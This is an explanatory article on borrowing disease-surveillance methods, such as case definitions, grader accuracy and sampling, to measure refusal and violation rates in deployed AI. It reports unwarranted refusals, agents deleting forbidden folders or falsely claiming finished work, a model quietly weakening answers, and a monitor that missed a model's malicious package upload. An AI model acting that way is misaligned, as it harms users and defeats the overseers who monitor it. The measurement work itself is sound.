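# Measuring refusal and violation rates in deployed AI with the methods of disease surveillance

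## What is disease surveillance, and what would its equivalent count in a deployed AI system?

Public health surveillance is the routine counting of disease so that officials can act on the counts. *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (German, Lee and colleagues, 2001), published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), defines it as the "ongoing, systematic collection, analysis, interpretation, and dissemination of data" about a health-related event to reduce illness and death. Officials use the results to spot outbreaks, follow trends and check whether a prevention programme worked. They do this with poor data, because many sick people never see a doctor and reports arrive late.

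Developers, regulators and researchers similarly want to know how often violations and refusals occur in the production traffic of a deployed AI system, such as a chatbot or a coding agent. Production traffic means the system's real conversations and agent runs, as opposed to tests. A violation is an output or action that breaks one of the system's written rules. A refusal occurs when the system declines all or part of a request, or a filter stops the answer. A refusal is unwarranted if the rules allow the request. These events are hard to count because some are rare, people disagree about what qualifies, and often nobody reports them.

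### From a sick patient to a published rate

The rate of a disease such as *Salmonella* infection, which people often catch from contaminated food, comes from reports of individual cases. CDC's *How We Conduct Case Surveillance* describes the usual process. A person feels ill and goes to a doctor, and a laboratory confirms the infection. State law requires the hospital, doctor or laboratory to report the case to the health department, which looks for an outbreak and offers testing to people who may have caught the infection. The department then voluntarily sends the record to CDC without identifying details.

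Someone has to decide whether the patient counts, using a case definition, which is a set of written criteria for what to include. Under the definition from CDC (2017), a patient is a confirmed case if a laboratory has isolated the bacterium from a specimen. A patient with only a positive rapid test, which detects the bacterium without growing it, is a probable case. So is a patient with matching symptoms and a link to a known case. A repeat result from the same person within 365 days does not count as a new case unless it shows a different strain.

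Dividing the count by a population gives a rate. CDC's *Nationally Notifiable Infectious Diseases and Conditions, United States* (2026) lists 69,705 cases among US residents for 2024, or roughly 20 per 100,000 people. *Effect of Diagnostic Test Type on Detection of Salmonella Infections* (Tierney, Louis and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 rate of 15.2 per 100,000 from FoodNet, a CDC network that searches for laboratory-diagnosed infections at ten sites. The two rates don't conflict, because FoodNet covers only those sites and its figure excludes infections acquired abroad.

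Both rates miss everyone whose illness never reached a laboratory. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* (Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many people that is. The researchers used a survey that asked people with diarrhoea whether they had seen a doctor and given a sample, along with data on which germs laboratories test for and how often the tests succeed. They estimated that there were about 39 illnesses for each confirmed *Salmonella* case, or about 2.2 million illnesses a year from some 56,000 confirmed cases. After they removed infections from foreign travel and from sources other than food, the estimate was 1.28 million, with a 90% credible interval (the range that has a 90% chance of containing the true number, according to their model) of 866,000 to 1.76 million.

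### The same path in an AI system

Each step has a counterpart in an AI service. The grader in the third row is the person or AI model that decides whether a logged conversation meets the case definition. Exposure, the denominator of the rate, is the number of opportunities for the event to occur.

| Step | *Salmonella* | Deployed AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A person falls ill | The system breaks a rule or refuses a request |
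| Record | A specimen and a laboratory result | A log of the conversation, or a user's report |
| Decision | Laboratory and health department apply the case definition | A grader applies the case definition |
| Count | Cases in a year | Conversations in a week that meet the definition |
| Exposure | Residents of the area | Conversations, users or hours of agent work |
| Published rate | Cases per 100,000 residents | Violations per 100,000 conversations |

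Disease surveillance and AI monitoring differ most in how cases are recorded. An illness is recorded only if the patient seeks care, whereas an AI service can log every conversation automatically. A developer can still miss cases because nobody examines the log, the grader misjudges it, or the log no longer exists. The log also doesn't capture harm that happens after the conversation ends, when a user acts on bad advice.

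The choice of exposure can change the rate considerably. Suppose 100,000 users hold a million conversations, and 200 of them, each with a different user, contain a violation. The rate is 20 per 100,000 conversations or 200 per 100,000 users. German and colleagues advise keeping the source of the denominator the same when measuring a trend, and this advice also applies to deployed AI. If a developer switched from users to conversations halfway through the year, the rate would appear to fall by 90%.

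### The basic measures

Prevalence is the share of a defined set that meets the case definition. If a chatbot holds one million conversations in a week and 1,000 of them contain a violation, the prevalence is 0.1%. Incidence is the number of new cases per unit of exposure over a period. An agent that commits 30 new violations in 10,000 hours of work has an incidence of 3 per 1,000 hours. The two measures are nearly the same for short conversations but differ for long-running agents. An agent that obtains forbidden access to a server and keeps it for a month counts as one new case, but it adds to the prevalence in every week of that month.

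Three more measures describe the grader. Sensitivity is the share of true cases it detects, so a grader with 90% sensitivity finds 900 of the 1,000 violations. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases it wrongly labels as cases. At a rate of 1%, the grader flags 9,990 of the 999,000 clean conversations. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged events that are true cases, which here is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%. About eleven of every twelve flags are false alarms, so a developer who published the flagged share as the violation rate would report almost eleven times the true rate.

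Violations are so rare in this example that false flags far outnumber true ones, even though the grader wrongly flags only a small share of clean conversations. If one conversation in ten contained a violation, the same grader's positive predictive value would be 91%.

Surveillance can also be passive or active. In passive surveillance, a health department waits for reports, as a developer does when it gives users a button for flagging bad answers. In active surveillance, the department searches for cases, as a developer does when it grades a random sample of conversations every week. German and colleagues describe both in Vermont, where the existing system relied on doctors to send in reports, while a newer one had a health department employee telephone a sample of practices every week. In Kentucky in 1983, actively soliciting reports of hepatitis A cost about $4,300 and found nine cases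 that the passive system would have missed. Preventive treatment of those patients' contacts averted an estimated seven more.

Passive reports from AI users are likely to be biased as well as incomplete, because users have a reason to complain about an unwarranted refusal but not about receiving help they requested with a crime.

### How CDC judges a surveillance system

CDC's 2001 guidelines list nine attributes for assessing a surveillance system, including sensitivity and positive predictive value (which they call "predictive value positive"). Both apply to the whole system as well as to a single test. For example, if a perfect grader checks only a tenth of the traffic, the system detects about a tenth of the cases.

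Representativeness means that the data accurately describe when events occur and how they are distributed across places and people. If a developer grades only English conversations from its consumer app, its data are unrepresentative when most violations occur in other languages or in products that business customers have built. Timeliness is how quickly the system moves from one step to the next. German and colleagues cite a study of *Shigella*, a cause of contagious diarrhoea, in which the typical case reached officials 11 days after symptoms began, long enough for two further rounds of transmission. Acceptability is the willingness of people and organisations to take part. In an AI service, these include users, who must tolerate some reading of their conversations, and business customers, who can insist that no logs are kept.

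Of the other four attributes, simplicity covers a system's structure and ease of operation. Flexibility is its ability to take on a new kind of event or a changed definition at little extra cost. Data quality is the completeness and validity of its records. Stability is whether it works reliably and is available when people need it. Improving one attribute can worsen another; for example, raising sensitivity may lower predictive value, because broader criteria also pick up more non-cases.

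German and colleagues point out that a surveillance system that misses most cases can still show a trend, as long as its sensitivity stays reasonably constant. FoodNet's sensitivity to *Salmonella* may have changed. Tierney and colleagues report that its overall rate barely moved between 2006–2014 and 2015–2023, from 15.8 to 16.1 per 100,000. Over the same periods, infections diagnosed by growing the bacterium fell from 15.7 to 9.9 per 100,000, while those diagnosed by newer rapid tests rose from 0.2 to 6.2. The rapid tests were more likely to pick up mild illnesses, many of which doctors would probably have missed before, so better detection may be masking a real decline in disease. Similarly, a developer that replaces its grader with a more capable model in the middle of a series could see the measured violation rate hold steady or rise while the system is improving.

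### Why a test score is not a rate in use

Developers often publish failure rates on fixed sets of prompts, and readers easily mistake these for rates in production traffic. For example, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from a new test about users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model produced disallowed content in 72.7% of cases, and the October version did so in 7.4%. OpenAI had built the test around situations that its existing models handled badly, and it warned that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Readers may still misread the rates because the collection that includes the test is called Production Benchmarks.

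The rate in use depends on how common each kind of prompt is:

$$r = \sum_k w_k f_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of traffic made up of prompts of kind $k$, and $f_k$ is the failure rate on that kind. A test of difficult prompts helps estimate $f_k$ for a few kinds but doesn't measure $w_k$. Treating the October model's 7.4% failure rate on the mental-health test as its rate in use would therefore be like estimating how common pneumonia is from the patients in a chest ward. If one conversation in 1,000 resembled that test and the model failed on no others, its overall rate would be 7.4 per 100,000 conversations. If one in 10,000 did, the rate would be 0.74 per 100,000.

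Such tests are still good for comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts, but the size of the improvement may not carry over to deployment. The failure rate on the mental-health test fell by about 90%, while OpenAI estimated that responses falling short of its desired behaviour fell by 65–80%.

### Proposals to borrow from epidemiology

Two recent papers explicitly compare AI monitoring with public health, though they use different parts of the comparison. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, start from public databases of AI incidents. They argue that a rising count in these databases reflects a mix of how often harm occurs per unit of exposure, how widely people use the system, and how readily anyone reports what went wrong. They propose sorting each type of incident into one of six phases, from no evidenced occurrence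 through rapid expansion to "rare and mitigated". They found statistical models alone inadequate for assigning phases and concluded that panels of experts should decide with the models' help.

In the more ambitious *AI Epidemiology*, Tempest-Walters (2025) argues that institutions can learn which AI outputs to distrust without understanding the model's internals, just as doctors linked smoking to lung cancer decades before anyone knew the molecular mechanism. The proposed software would record each recommendation an AI makes to a professional, score it for risk, accuracy and fit with the institution's guidelines, and note whether the professional followed it. An output counts as a failure if the professional overrides it, or follows it and the result is bad. After thousands of cases, the software could warn a doctor that colleagues usually reject advice of this kind.

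The evidence so far is thin. Tempest-Walters gave GPT-5 three eye cases, had a second AI tool summarise and score the answers, and asked one ophthalmologist to check the result. The ophthalmologist agreed with 17 of 18 entries. But the tool rated all three answers "high" for both accuracy and fit with guidelines, so the test could not show whether it recognises a bad answer. The paper also reports an intraclass correlation (a standard measure of agreement between raters) of 0.89, but this appears to be only the proportion of scores on which the tool and the ophthalmologist agreed, eight out of nine.

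Tempest-Walters acknowledges a further problem with defining failure by expert overrides, which are human judgements, and experts can all be wrong in the same way. If loan officers are biased against some group of applicants, the software could learn that bias as truth. Tempest-Walters proposes checking overrides against real outcomes, such as whether the borrower repaid. That may work for loans, but a consumer chatbot usually has neither an expert overseeing it nor a recorded outcome. Tempest-Walters also likens the method to clinical epidemiology, which predicts risk for individual patients, and distinguishes it from surveillance. The older methods of surveillance are better suited to measuring how often a system breaks its rules.

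### Where the comparison is weak

Patients differ in age, immunity and history, and even a contagious disease takes time to spread between them. But copies of one AI model share the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so if an update introduces a fault, every copy has it within hours. A rate measured on last week's version may therefore be a poor guide to this week's, however large the sample. Anyone publishing a rate needs to state the model version and the dates it covers.

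Users also adapt, in ways that change the numerator and the denominator together. People who meet a refusal may rephrase the request, which can turn one unmet need into five logged refusals. Or they may stop asking, which lowers the refusal rate even though the system would still refuse the same requests. Bacteria evolve too, but users can adapt deliberately, using what they know about how violations are defined. Those who want forbidden output can look for wording that works and share it.

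The main obstacle to trusting a published rate is that an AI developer often writes the rules, runs the system, holds the logs, chooses the grader and supplies the denominator. In disease surveillance, the hospitals and laboratories that report *Salmonella* do not produce the bacterium, and the population figures often come from a separate agency, the Census Bureau. OpenAI's mental-health test is a small-scale example of the developer's control, in which the company wrote the policy, built the test and used AI graders to score its own model. When a developer in that position reports a fall in violations, an outsider who sees only the rate cannot tell whether the model improved, the developer narrowed the definition of a violation, or a new grader misses more violations.

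## What counts as a refusal or a violation?

Epidemiologists settle the case definition before they count cases, so that a difference between two rates is likely to be real and not the result of classifying cases differently. According to *Lesson 1* of a CDC epidemiology course, the criteria usually combine symptoms with laboratory tests, and outbreak investigators add limits on time, place and person. Investigators of a listeriosis outbreak in North Carolina in 2000 counted a patient only if a laboratory had isolated the bacterium from a normally sterile part of the body, the patient lived in Winston-Salem, and the illness began between 24 October and 4 January.

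### Suspected, probable and confirmed cases

Evidence about a patient often arrives gradually, so many definitions have tiers, as the one for *Salmonella* does. Under the 1996 US definition of measles, anyone with a fever and a rash is a suspected case. A probable case has a specific set of symptoms, including a rash that lasts at least three days, but no informative test result and no known link to a confirmed case. A confirmed case has either a positive laboratory test or both those symptoms and a link to a confirmed case. Officials reclassify people as results come in, and some turn out not to be cases.

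How loose a definition should be depends on its purpose. A suspected case of rubella is "any generalized rash illness of acute onset", which also covers measles, chickenpox and drug allergies. Officials accept these unrelated cases when missing a single real one would be dangerous, as with plague or anthrax. An investigator tracing the source of a *Salmonella* outbreak wants a strict definition, because including people with diarrhoea from other causes would obscure the pattern. Similarly, a developer watching for help with biological weapons might use a loose definition and accept false alarms. If it wanted to know which training change had made an agent dishonest, it would study only confirmed cases.

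CDC also warns doctors not to use surveillance definitions to diagnose patients. A definition that works for counting may be too crude for decisions about one patient or one AI user. OpenAI tells users that a notice from its automated safety systems does not by itself mean the company has found that they broke its policies.

### How a new definition doubled the number of AIDS cases

Before 1993, CDC counted adults and adolescents with HIV as AIDS cases once they developed one of a list of illnesses. In January 1993 it added three illnesses to the list and, more importantly, began counting those whose laboratory tests showed severe immune damage, defined by a low count of the CD4+ cells that HIV destroys. CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults* gives the case counts before and after the change.

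| | 1992 | 1993 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported cases | 49,016 | 103,500 | +111% |
| Cases reported on the old criteria | 49,016 | 48,068 | −2% |
| Cases reported on the added criteria | none | 55,432 | |

Much of the jump was a one-time effect. Doctors had diagnosed 56% of the cases reported in 1993 in earlier years, and quarterly reports fell from 33,875 at the start of the year to 18,957 at the end. A developer that adds a category of violation and then searches its stored logs would see a similar spike. Dating each case by when it happened, instead of when someone found it, would remove the spike.

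The 2% fall is also an imperfect measure of the epidemic, because the old-criteria count missed some patients who met those criteria. A doctor who had already reported a patient for a low CD4+ count might never report the illness that followed. CDC's *Trends in AIDS Diagnosis and Reporting Under the Expanded Surveillance Definition* estimated when each patient reported only for a low CD4+ count would have developed one of the listed illnesses, typically after 19 months. It added these estimates to the illnesses that doctors had reported, corrected for late reports, and found about 60,000 cases in 1992 and 62,000 in 1993, a rise of 3%. AIDS cases in 1993 therefore more than doubled, fell slightly or rose slightly, depending on the definition and method.

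### Refusals and violations in one table

Whether the system handled a request correctly depends on whether the rules required a refusal and whether the system refused. This table sorts a million invented requests by those two facts.

| | System refused | System answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules required refusal | 1,800 warranted refusals ($a$) | 200 violations ($b$) | 2,000 |
| Rules allowed an answer | 5,000 unwarranted refusals ($c$) | 993,000 proper answers ($d$) | 998,000 |
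| Total | 6,800 | 993,200 | 1,000,000 |

The overall refusal rate is 0.68%, but that number alone is hard to interpret because it mixes warranted and unwarranted refusals. The violation rate depends on the denominator. With $N$ for all requests,

$$\frac{b}{N} = \frac{a+b}{N} \times \frac{b}{a+b}$$

or 0.02% = 0.2% × 10%. The system breaks its rules on one request in 5,000 overall, but on one in ten of the requests it should refuse. If twice as many people made forbidden requests and the system still refused 90% of them, the rate per request would double to about 0.04% with no change in the system's behaviour. The 10% describes the system, and the 0.02% describes how often violations happen in use. A developer should publish both.

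The unwarranted refusal rate is about 0.5% whether the denominator is all requests or only those the rules allow, because nearly all requests are allowed. The rate can still be much higher for one type of request. If 20,000 of the allowed requests concern biology and 4,000 of those are refused, the unwarranted refusal rate for allowed biology requests is 20%.

Published refusal rates often leave some conversations out of the denominator. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) studied refusals in public chat logs, but only in conversations whose first message an automated moderation tool rated at least slightly risky. Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, refused 68% of these conversations, which is not its refusal rate across all traffic. The labels also record only whether the model refused, so the 68% includes both warranted and unwarranted refusals.

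Researchers do not always sort requests by the developer's written rules. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) defines over-refusal as refusing a benign task, such as translation, "irrespective of the sensitivity or harmfulness of the underlying content". By that definition, a model that declines to translate a bomb-making manual has over-refused, but the refusal is warranted if the developer's rules forbid passing on such instructions in any language. When the rules let the system choose whether to comply, the request belongs in a third row, where neither complying nor refusing counts as an error.

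The table covers only violations in which the system answers a request it should have refused. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) lists 19 categories that OpenAI tracks. Eleven concern disallowed content, and the other eight include lying about tools and misrepresenting whether work is complete. An agent can do either while carrying out an innocent request. A suitable denominator for these violations is the number of times the system could have committed them, such as the number of runs in which an agent reported on its own work.

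### Hard cases

Many responses are neither a plain refusal nor a plain answer. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and sorted the responses into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. They judged each response by what the model delivered, because models sometimes say they are refusing and then answer anyway. The models complied fully in 17% of cases, partially in 4% and not at all in 77%. A filter blocked the request in the remaining 2%.

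A partial answer can be both a refusal and a violation. If a user asks for two forbidden recipes and the system provides only one, it has refused part of the request and broken the rules by providing the other. The grader should record both. If only one recipe was forbidden and the system withheld that one, it has followed the rules.

Evasive answers are easier to classify by what the user received. Li and colleagues found that 10% of non-compliant responses left the user to infer the refusal, and 39% supplied some substantive alternative. Suppose a nursing student asks for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller and gets a paragraph about storing medicines. The system has refused, even if the paragraph sounds helpful. If the system asks a clarifying question instead, it hasn't declined yet, so the grader should wait for the user's reply and mark the request unresolved if none comes.

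Filters add a complication because they can act after the model has written some or all of its answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that safety classifiers on several Claude models can stop a response before any text appears or partway through. Users experience both as refusals. Li and colleagues left filter blocks out of their detailed analysis, but a developer should count them and record where each block happened, because a faulty filter and an overcautious model need different fixes.

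If a filter blocks text that broke the rules before the user reads it, the model failed but the system as a whole did not. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, face a similar question about accidents that almost happened. They accept "near harm" events as incidents, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024). A developer could log the blocked text as a near miss and leave it out of the violation rate. If the user read forbidden text before the filter acted, the case is a violation.

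A system can also pass the request to another model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that in Claude's apps, some flagged requests go to a less capable model and the user sees a notice. If that model answers in full, the system has not refused. The answer may still be worse, so downgraded answers need a separate code in the log. For business customers who switch on this feature, later requests in the conversation can go straight to the second model for about an hour. Those replies carry no refusal marker, because no model declined the requests. If the weaker model wrote twenty replies in a conversation, counting refusal markers would therefore give only one event.

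Users don't always see a notice. In September 2025, Willison (2025) quoted OpenAI's head of ChatGPT as saying that the product had begun switching models for individual messages on sensitive topics and would tell users which model was active if they asked. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would quietly weaken its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. After an outcry, Anthropic agreed to make the intervention visible (Willison, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). A deliberately weakened answer is a partial refusal because it withholds part of what the user asked for, but a grader who read only the transcript could easily have mistaken it for a full answer. To identify such cases reliably, the grader would need the developer's record of when the safeguard acted.

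An agent that deletes a folder the user told it to leave alone commits a violation, even if it then admits the deletion. The log should record the admission as a detail of the case, because it affects how serious the case is and how quickly the user can recover. If the agent hides the deletion, it commits a second violation by misrepresenting its work. A definition that excused admitted violations would make the violation rate fall whenever agents became more candid, even if they deleted just as many folders.

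Some violations only show up across many messages. A user might gather a forbidden procedure through ten harmless-looking questions, or a chatbot might gradually encourage someone to depend on it instead of friends. The definition must then specify a window, such as one conversation or 30 days of a user's history, and what must happen within it. Paeth and colleagues describe the same difficulty with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal had no clear start or end, and editors could treat it as one incident or as one for each family. A developer can avoid arguing over each case by setting a rule beforehand, for example that a case begins with the first message at which the pattern meets the criteria.

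### Messages, conversations, users and agent runs

Each unit of counting can distort a rate in its own way.

| Unit | What counts as one case | What can distort the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Each reply that meets the definition | One persistent user can add many cases |
| Conversation | A conversation with at least one such reply | Long conversations offer more chances |
| User-week | A user with at least one such reply in a week | Ten events look the same as one |
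| Agent run | A run with at least one such event | A run can last a minute or a day |

A hypothetical weekly log of 20,000 replies in 5,000 conversations with 1,000 users contains 40 unwarranted refusals, spread over 16 conversations and 10 users. The rate is 0.2% of replies, 0.32% of conversations or 1% of users. The next week, the developer rewrites its refusal messages so that fewer people retry. Traffic stays the same, but there are now 20 unwarranted refusals in 16 conversations with 12 users. The developer could truthfully report that the rate halved to 0.1% of replies, stayed at 0.32% of conversations or rose to 1.2% of users.

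Real rates also depend on whether the unit is a user or a message. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Retries can be common. Kireyev examined conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share, and again kept only the riskier ones. After a refusal, 41% of users' next messages were empty, which made the model try again and often produced the content it had just refused. Of the messages with text, 78% repeated or escalated the request. Kireyev labels only the first reply in each conversation, so retries don't inflate the count, but a conversation still counts as refused if the user got the answer on the second attempt.

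The choice of which conversations to include can also change the rate. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports at least one refusal in 138 of 450 labelled conversations, or 30.7%. For some types of request, the labelling rule excluded conversations in which the user seemed content to receive a program instead of the result, so the remaining conversations over-represent refusals.

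Anyone measuring refusals in agent runs needs a rule for those the agent later reverses. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses different rules for two cybersecurity benchmarks. On Cybench, an attempt counts as refused only if it failed and either ended in a refusal or triggered a content filter. On BOTS, a refusal anywhere in the transcript counts. An agent that declined once and then finished the task correctly would therefore count as refusing on BOTS but not on Cybench.

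### A sample definition

An invented definition for one of the violations on OpenAI's list, misrepresenting completed work, might look like this.

| Element | False claim of completed work, version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Rule | An agent must not tell the user that it has finished a step it has not finished |
| Unit | One agent run; several false claims in the same run make one case |
| Date | The day of the first false claim |
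| Suspected | A user complains, or an automated check finds a claim with no matching action in the log |
| Probable | An AI grader with the full log judges the claim false, but no person has reviewed it |
| Confirmed | Two people, working separately, find from the log that the step failed or never ran |
| Not a case | A tool wrongly told the agent that the step had succeeded |
| Also record | Whether the agent corrected the claim before the user noticed |
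| Denominator | Runs in which the agent claimed to have finished at least one step |

Suppose an agent reports that all tests pass, but the automated check finds no test command in the log. The run is a suspected case. An AI grader reads the full log, agrees that no tests ran, and reclassifies the run as a probable case. Two reviewers then discover that the agent ran the tests through a tool the check doesn't cover, and that they passed. The run is therefore not a case, and the developer now knows that the check needs fixing.

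The criteria deliberately leave out whether the agent meant to deceive. Judging intent may require the model's private reasoning, which outside evaluators generally can't see. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld that reasoning from their AI grader, the error in their estimates for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. The average error across all misalignment categories rose much less, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

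A developer using this definition should publish a separate count for each tier. If 100,000 eligible runs produced 400 cases that were at least suspected, and reviewers had confirmed 60 of them, readers could compare the two figures to see how much of the count still depended on unreviewed evidence.

### How often do raters agree?

Even with written criteria, two people can label the same response differently. The simplest measure is the share of responses on which they agree, but this can look high just because one label is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

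$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare events. Suppose two raters read 1,000 conversations and each flags ten as violations, but only five of the flagged conversations are the same. The raters agree on 99% of all conversations, yet kappa is only 0.49. They agree on a third of the 15 conversations that at least one of them flagged.

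Annotators often disagree about partial refusals. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), two annotators from outside the research team labelled 500 items and agreed on 95.8%, with a kappa of 0.84. They agreed on 97% of refusals but only 49% of partial refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pairs drawn from three annotators agreed on 90–95% of responses. Ambiguous responses included requests for clarification and admissions of limited ability followed by partial help.

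In a study by Li and colleagues, two raters agreed on whether the model complied in each of 100 responses. But both raters were study authors, and the team had refined its criteria over three rounds of practice. The result shows that detailed criteria and training can produce high agreement, though newcomers using the same codebook might agree less. An AI grader, GPT-5.5, matched the raters' labels on 95 of the 100 responses.

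Judging whether a response was good is harder than judging whether it was a refusal. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), mental health clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. If half the responses were undesirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance, would be between 0.42 and 0.54. With that much disagreement, changing the clinicians could change the measured rate even if the model stayed the same. A developer can reduce this risk by having the same people rate old and new responses in random order, without knowing which model wrote them.

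### When the rules or definitions change

The two-by-two table helps separate a change in the system from a change in its rules. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), another update in September could reduce cybersecurity interventions per session by roughly 60% for some users. If the rules stayed the same, these updates changed how the system responded. Users got more answers from the stronger model, but the rules may forbid some of those answers, so the developer has to check for violations as well as unwarranted refusals.

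If Anthropic had instead rewritten its rules to allow more biology questions and left the safeguards unchanged, the system would have refused the same requests. Some of those refusals would have become unwarranted, so the unwarranted refusal rate would have risen.

Keeping a definition fixed can also create a false trend if the system's style changes. *Beyond Success Rate* identifies refusals partly by searching for phrases that apologise, express inability or cite policy. Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 0–4%. A detector that relied on apologies alone would have shown refusals almost disappearing.

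Definitions still have to change as people learn more. CDC published its first definition of SARS, a new respiratory disease, on 21 March 2003 and had revised it several times by June. OpenAI warns that its criteria for sensitive conversations will change and that later measurements may not be directly comparable with earlier ones. Each published rate therefore needs the version number of its definition, and when the definition changes, the developer needs to grade some of the same conversations under both versions. Suppose a developer finds 50 violations per 100,000 conversations in March under version 1, and 80 in April under version 2. Regrading the April sample under version 1 gives 45. Violations fell by 10% on the old criteria, and the new definition added 35 per 100,000. A developer that deletes its logs after a few weeks can't make this comparison later, so it has to run both versions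 before retiring the old one.

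## Should a developer examine every conversation or a sample?

A random sample is usually enough to estimate how common a violation is, and it costs far less than grading everything. But it is a poor way to find a failure that happens a few times in many millions of conversations, because the sample will probably contain no examples of it. The developer of a large service therefore needs both a random sample and a wider search, and needs to keep their results separate because a count of cases found by searching isn't a rate.

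### Storing, scanning and grading

A developer that claims complete logging may mean that it stores every conversation so that someone could read it later. It may instead mean that a small classifier model scans every conversation and gives each one a risk score or a flag, or that a grader carefully judges every conversation against the full case definition.

Examining every conversation and examining a sample differ greatly in cost and in what they miss. The table is based on a hypothetical service with 100 million conversations a week, where a classifier costs a hundredth of a cent per conversation and a careful AI grader costs one cent per conversation.

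| Approach | Weekly cost | Delay | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | Storage only | Unlimited, if nobody looks | Whatever nobody reads |
| Scan everything | $10,000 | Seconds to hours | Violations the classifier doesn't recognise |
| Grade everything | $1,000,000 | Hours to days | The grader's own mistakes |
| Grade a random million | $10,000 | Hours to days | Failures too rare to appear in the sample |

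Human graders could not read everything at all. At three minutes per conversation, the job would occupy 125,000 people working full time.

AI graders have made large samples affordable, but they haven't ended sampling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content violating its policies. Replacing human reviewers with an AI model cut the cost per thousand labels by about 95% and the wait from days or weeks to less than 24 hours. Pinterest still grades only about 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy, out of a daily population that can reach tens of millions.

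Anthropic combines complete scanning with sampling to monitor its internal use of Claude. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one monitor covered all the extended reasoning that Claude produced in common agent software, but it had access only to the model's output, not the prompt. Another monitor had access to both and covered 25% of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools, and 0.02% of everything else. A further stage filtered out false alarms and sent about 50 agent runs a week to human researchers.

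Examining every conversation doesn't help if the monitor can't recognise the failure. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on a transcript in which Claude Mythos 5, during a security exercise, uploaded a malicious package to a real public software registry. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because Claude's written reasoning described its environment as a simulation. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. With the reasoning included, the monitor would probably have missed the incident even if it had read every transcript in the company.

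### How many conversations to grade

The precision of a random sample depends mainly on how many cases it contains. If violations occur at rate $p$, a sample of $n$ conversations contains $k = np$ cases on average. For rare events, chance makes that count vary by about $\sqrt{k}$, so the relative standard error, the typical size of the error as a share of the estimate, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{k} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

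A hundred cases give an error of about 10%, and halving the error takes four times as many cases. The next table applies this to a true rate of 10 per 100,000. The last column shows the 95% confidence interval if the sample contains exactly the expected number of cases.

| Conversations graded | Expected cases | Relative standard error | 95% interval, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 100% | 0.3–56 |
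| 100,000 | 10 | 32% | 4.8–18.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10% | 8.1–12.2 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 9.4–10.6 |

The total number of conversations on the service barely affects the precision of a sample. Grading a million conversations gives nearly the same precision whether the service handled 100 million that week or 10 billion.

Comparing the rates in two weeks takes more data than estimating the rate in one. If an update cut the rate from 10 to 5 per 100,000 conversations, weekly samples of 100,000 would contain about ten cases before the update and five after. Chance alone often produces a gap that large. With a million conversations in each sample, the counts would be about 100 and 50, and chance alone would very rarely produce that gap.

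The formula also assumes that the developer draws conversations independently. Grading 100 conversations from each of 1,000 users gives a less precise estimate than grading 100,000 independently drawn conversations, because one persistent user can supply dozens of violations while others supply none.

A bigger sample reduces only sampling error, so beyond some size it stops helping. Dobi and colleagues report that in many of Pinterest's policy areas, sampling error affects daily estimates less than the grader's inconsistency on borderline items or changes in the mix of topics.

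### When the sample contains no cases

Finding zero violations doesn't show that the rate is zero. The chance that $n$ random conversations contain no cases is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with an empty sample:

$$e^{-np} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

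If a random sample of n conversations contains no violations, the upper 95% confidence limit on the violation rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A developer who finds no violations in 10,000 conversations can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 30 per 100,000. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a sample of that size would still contain no violations 37% of the time.

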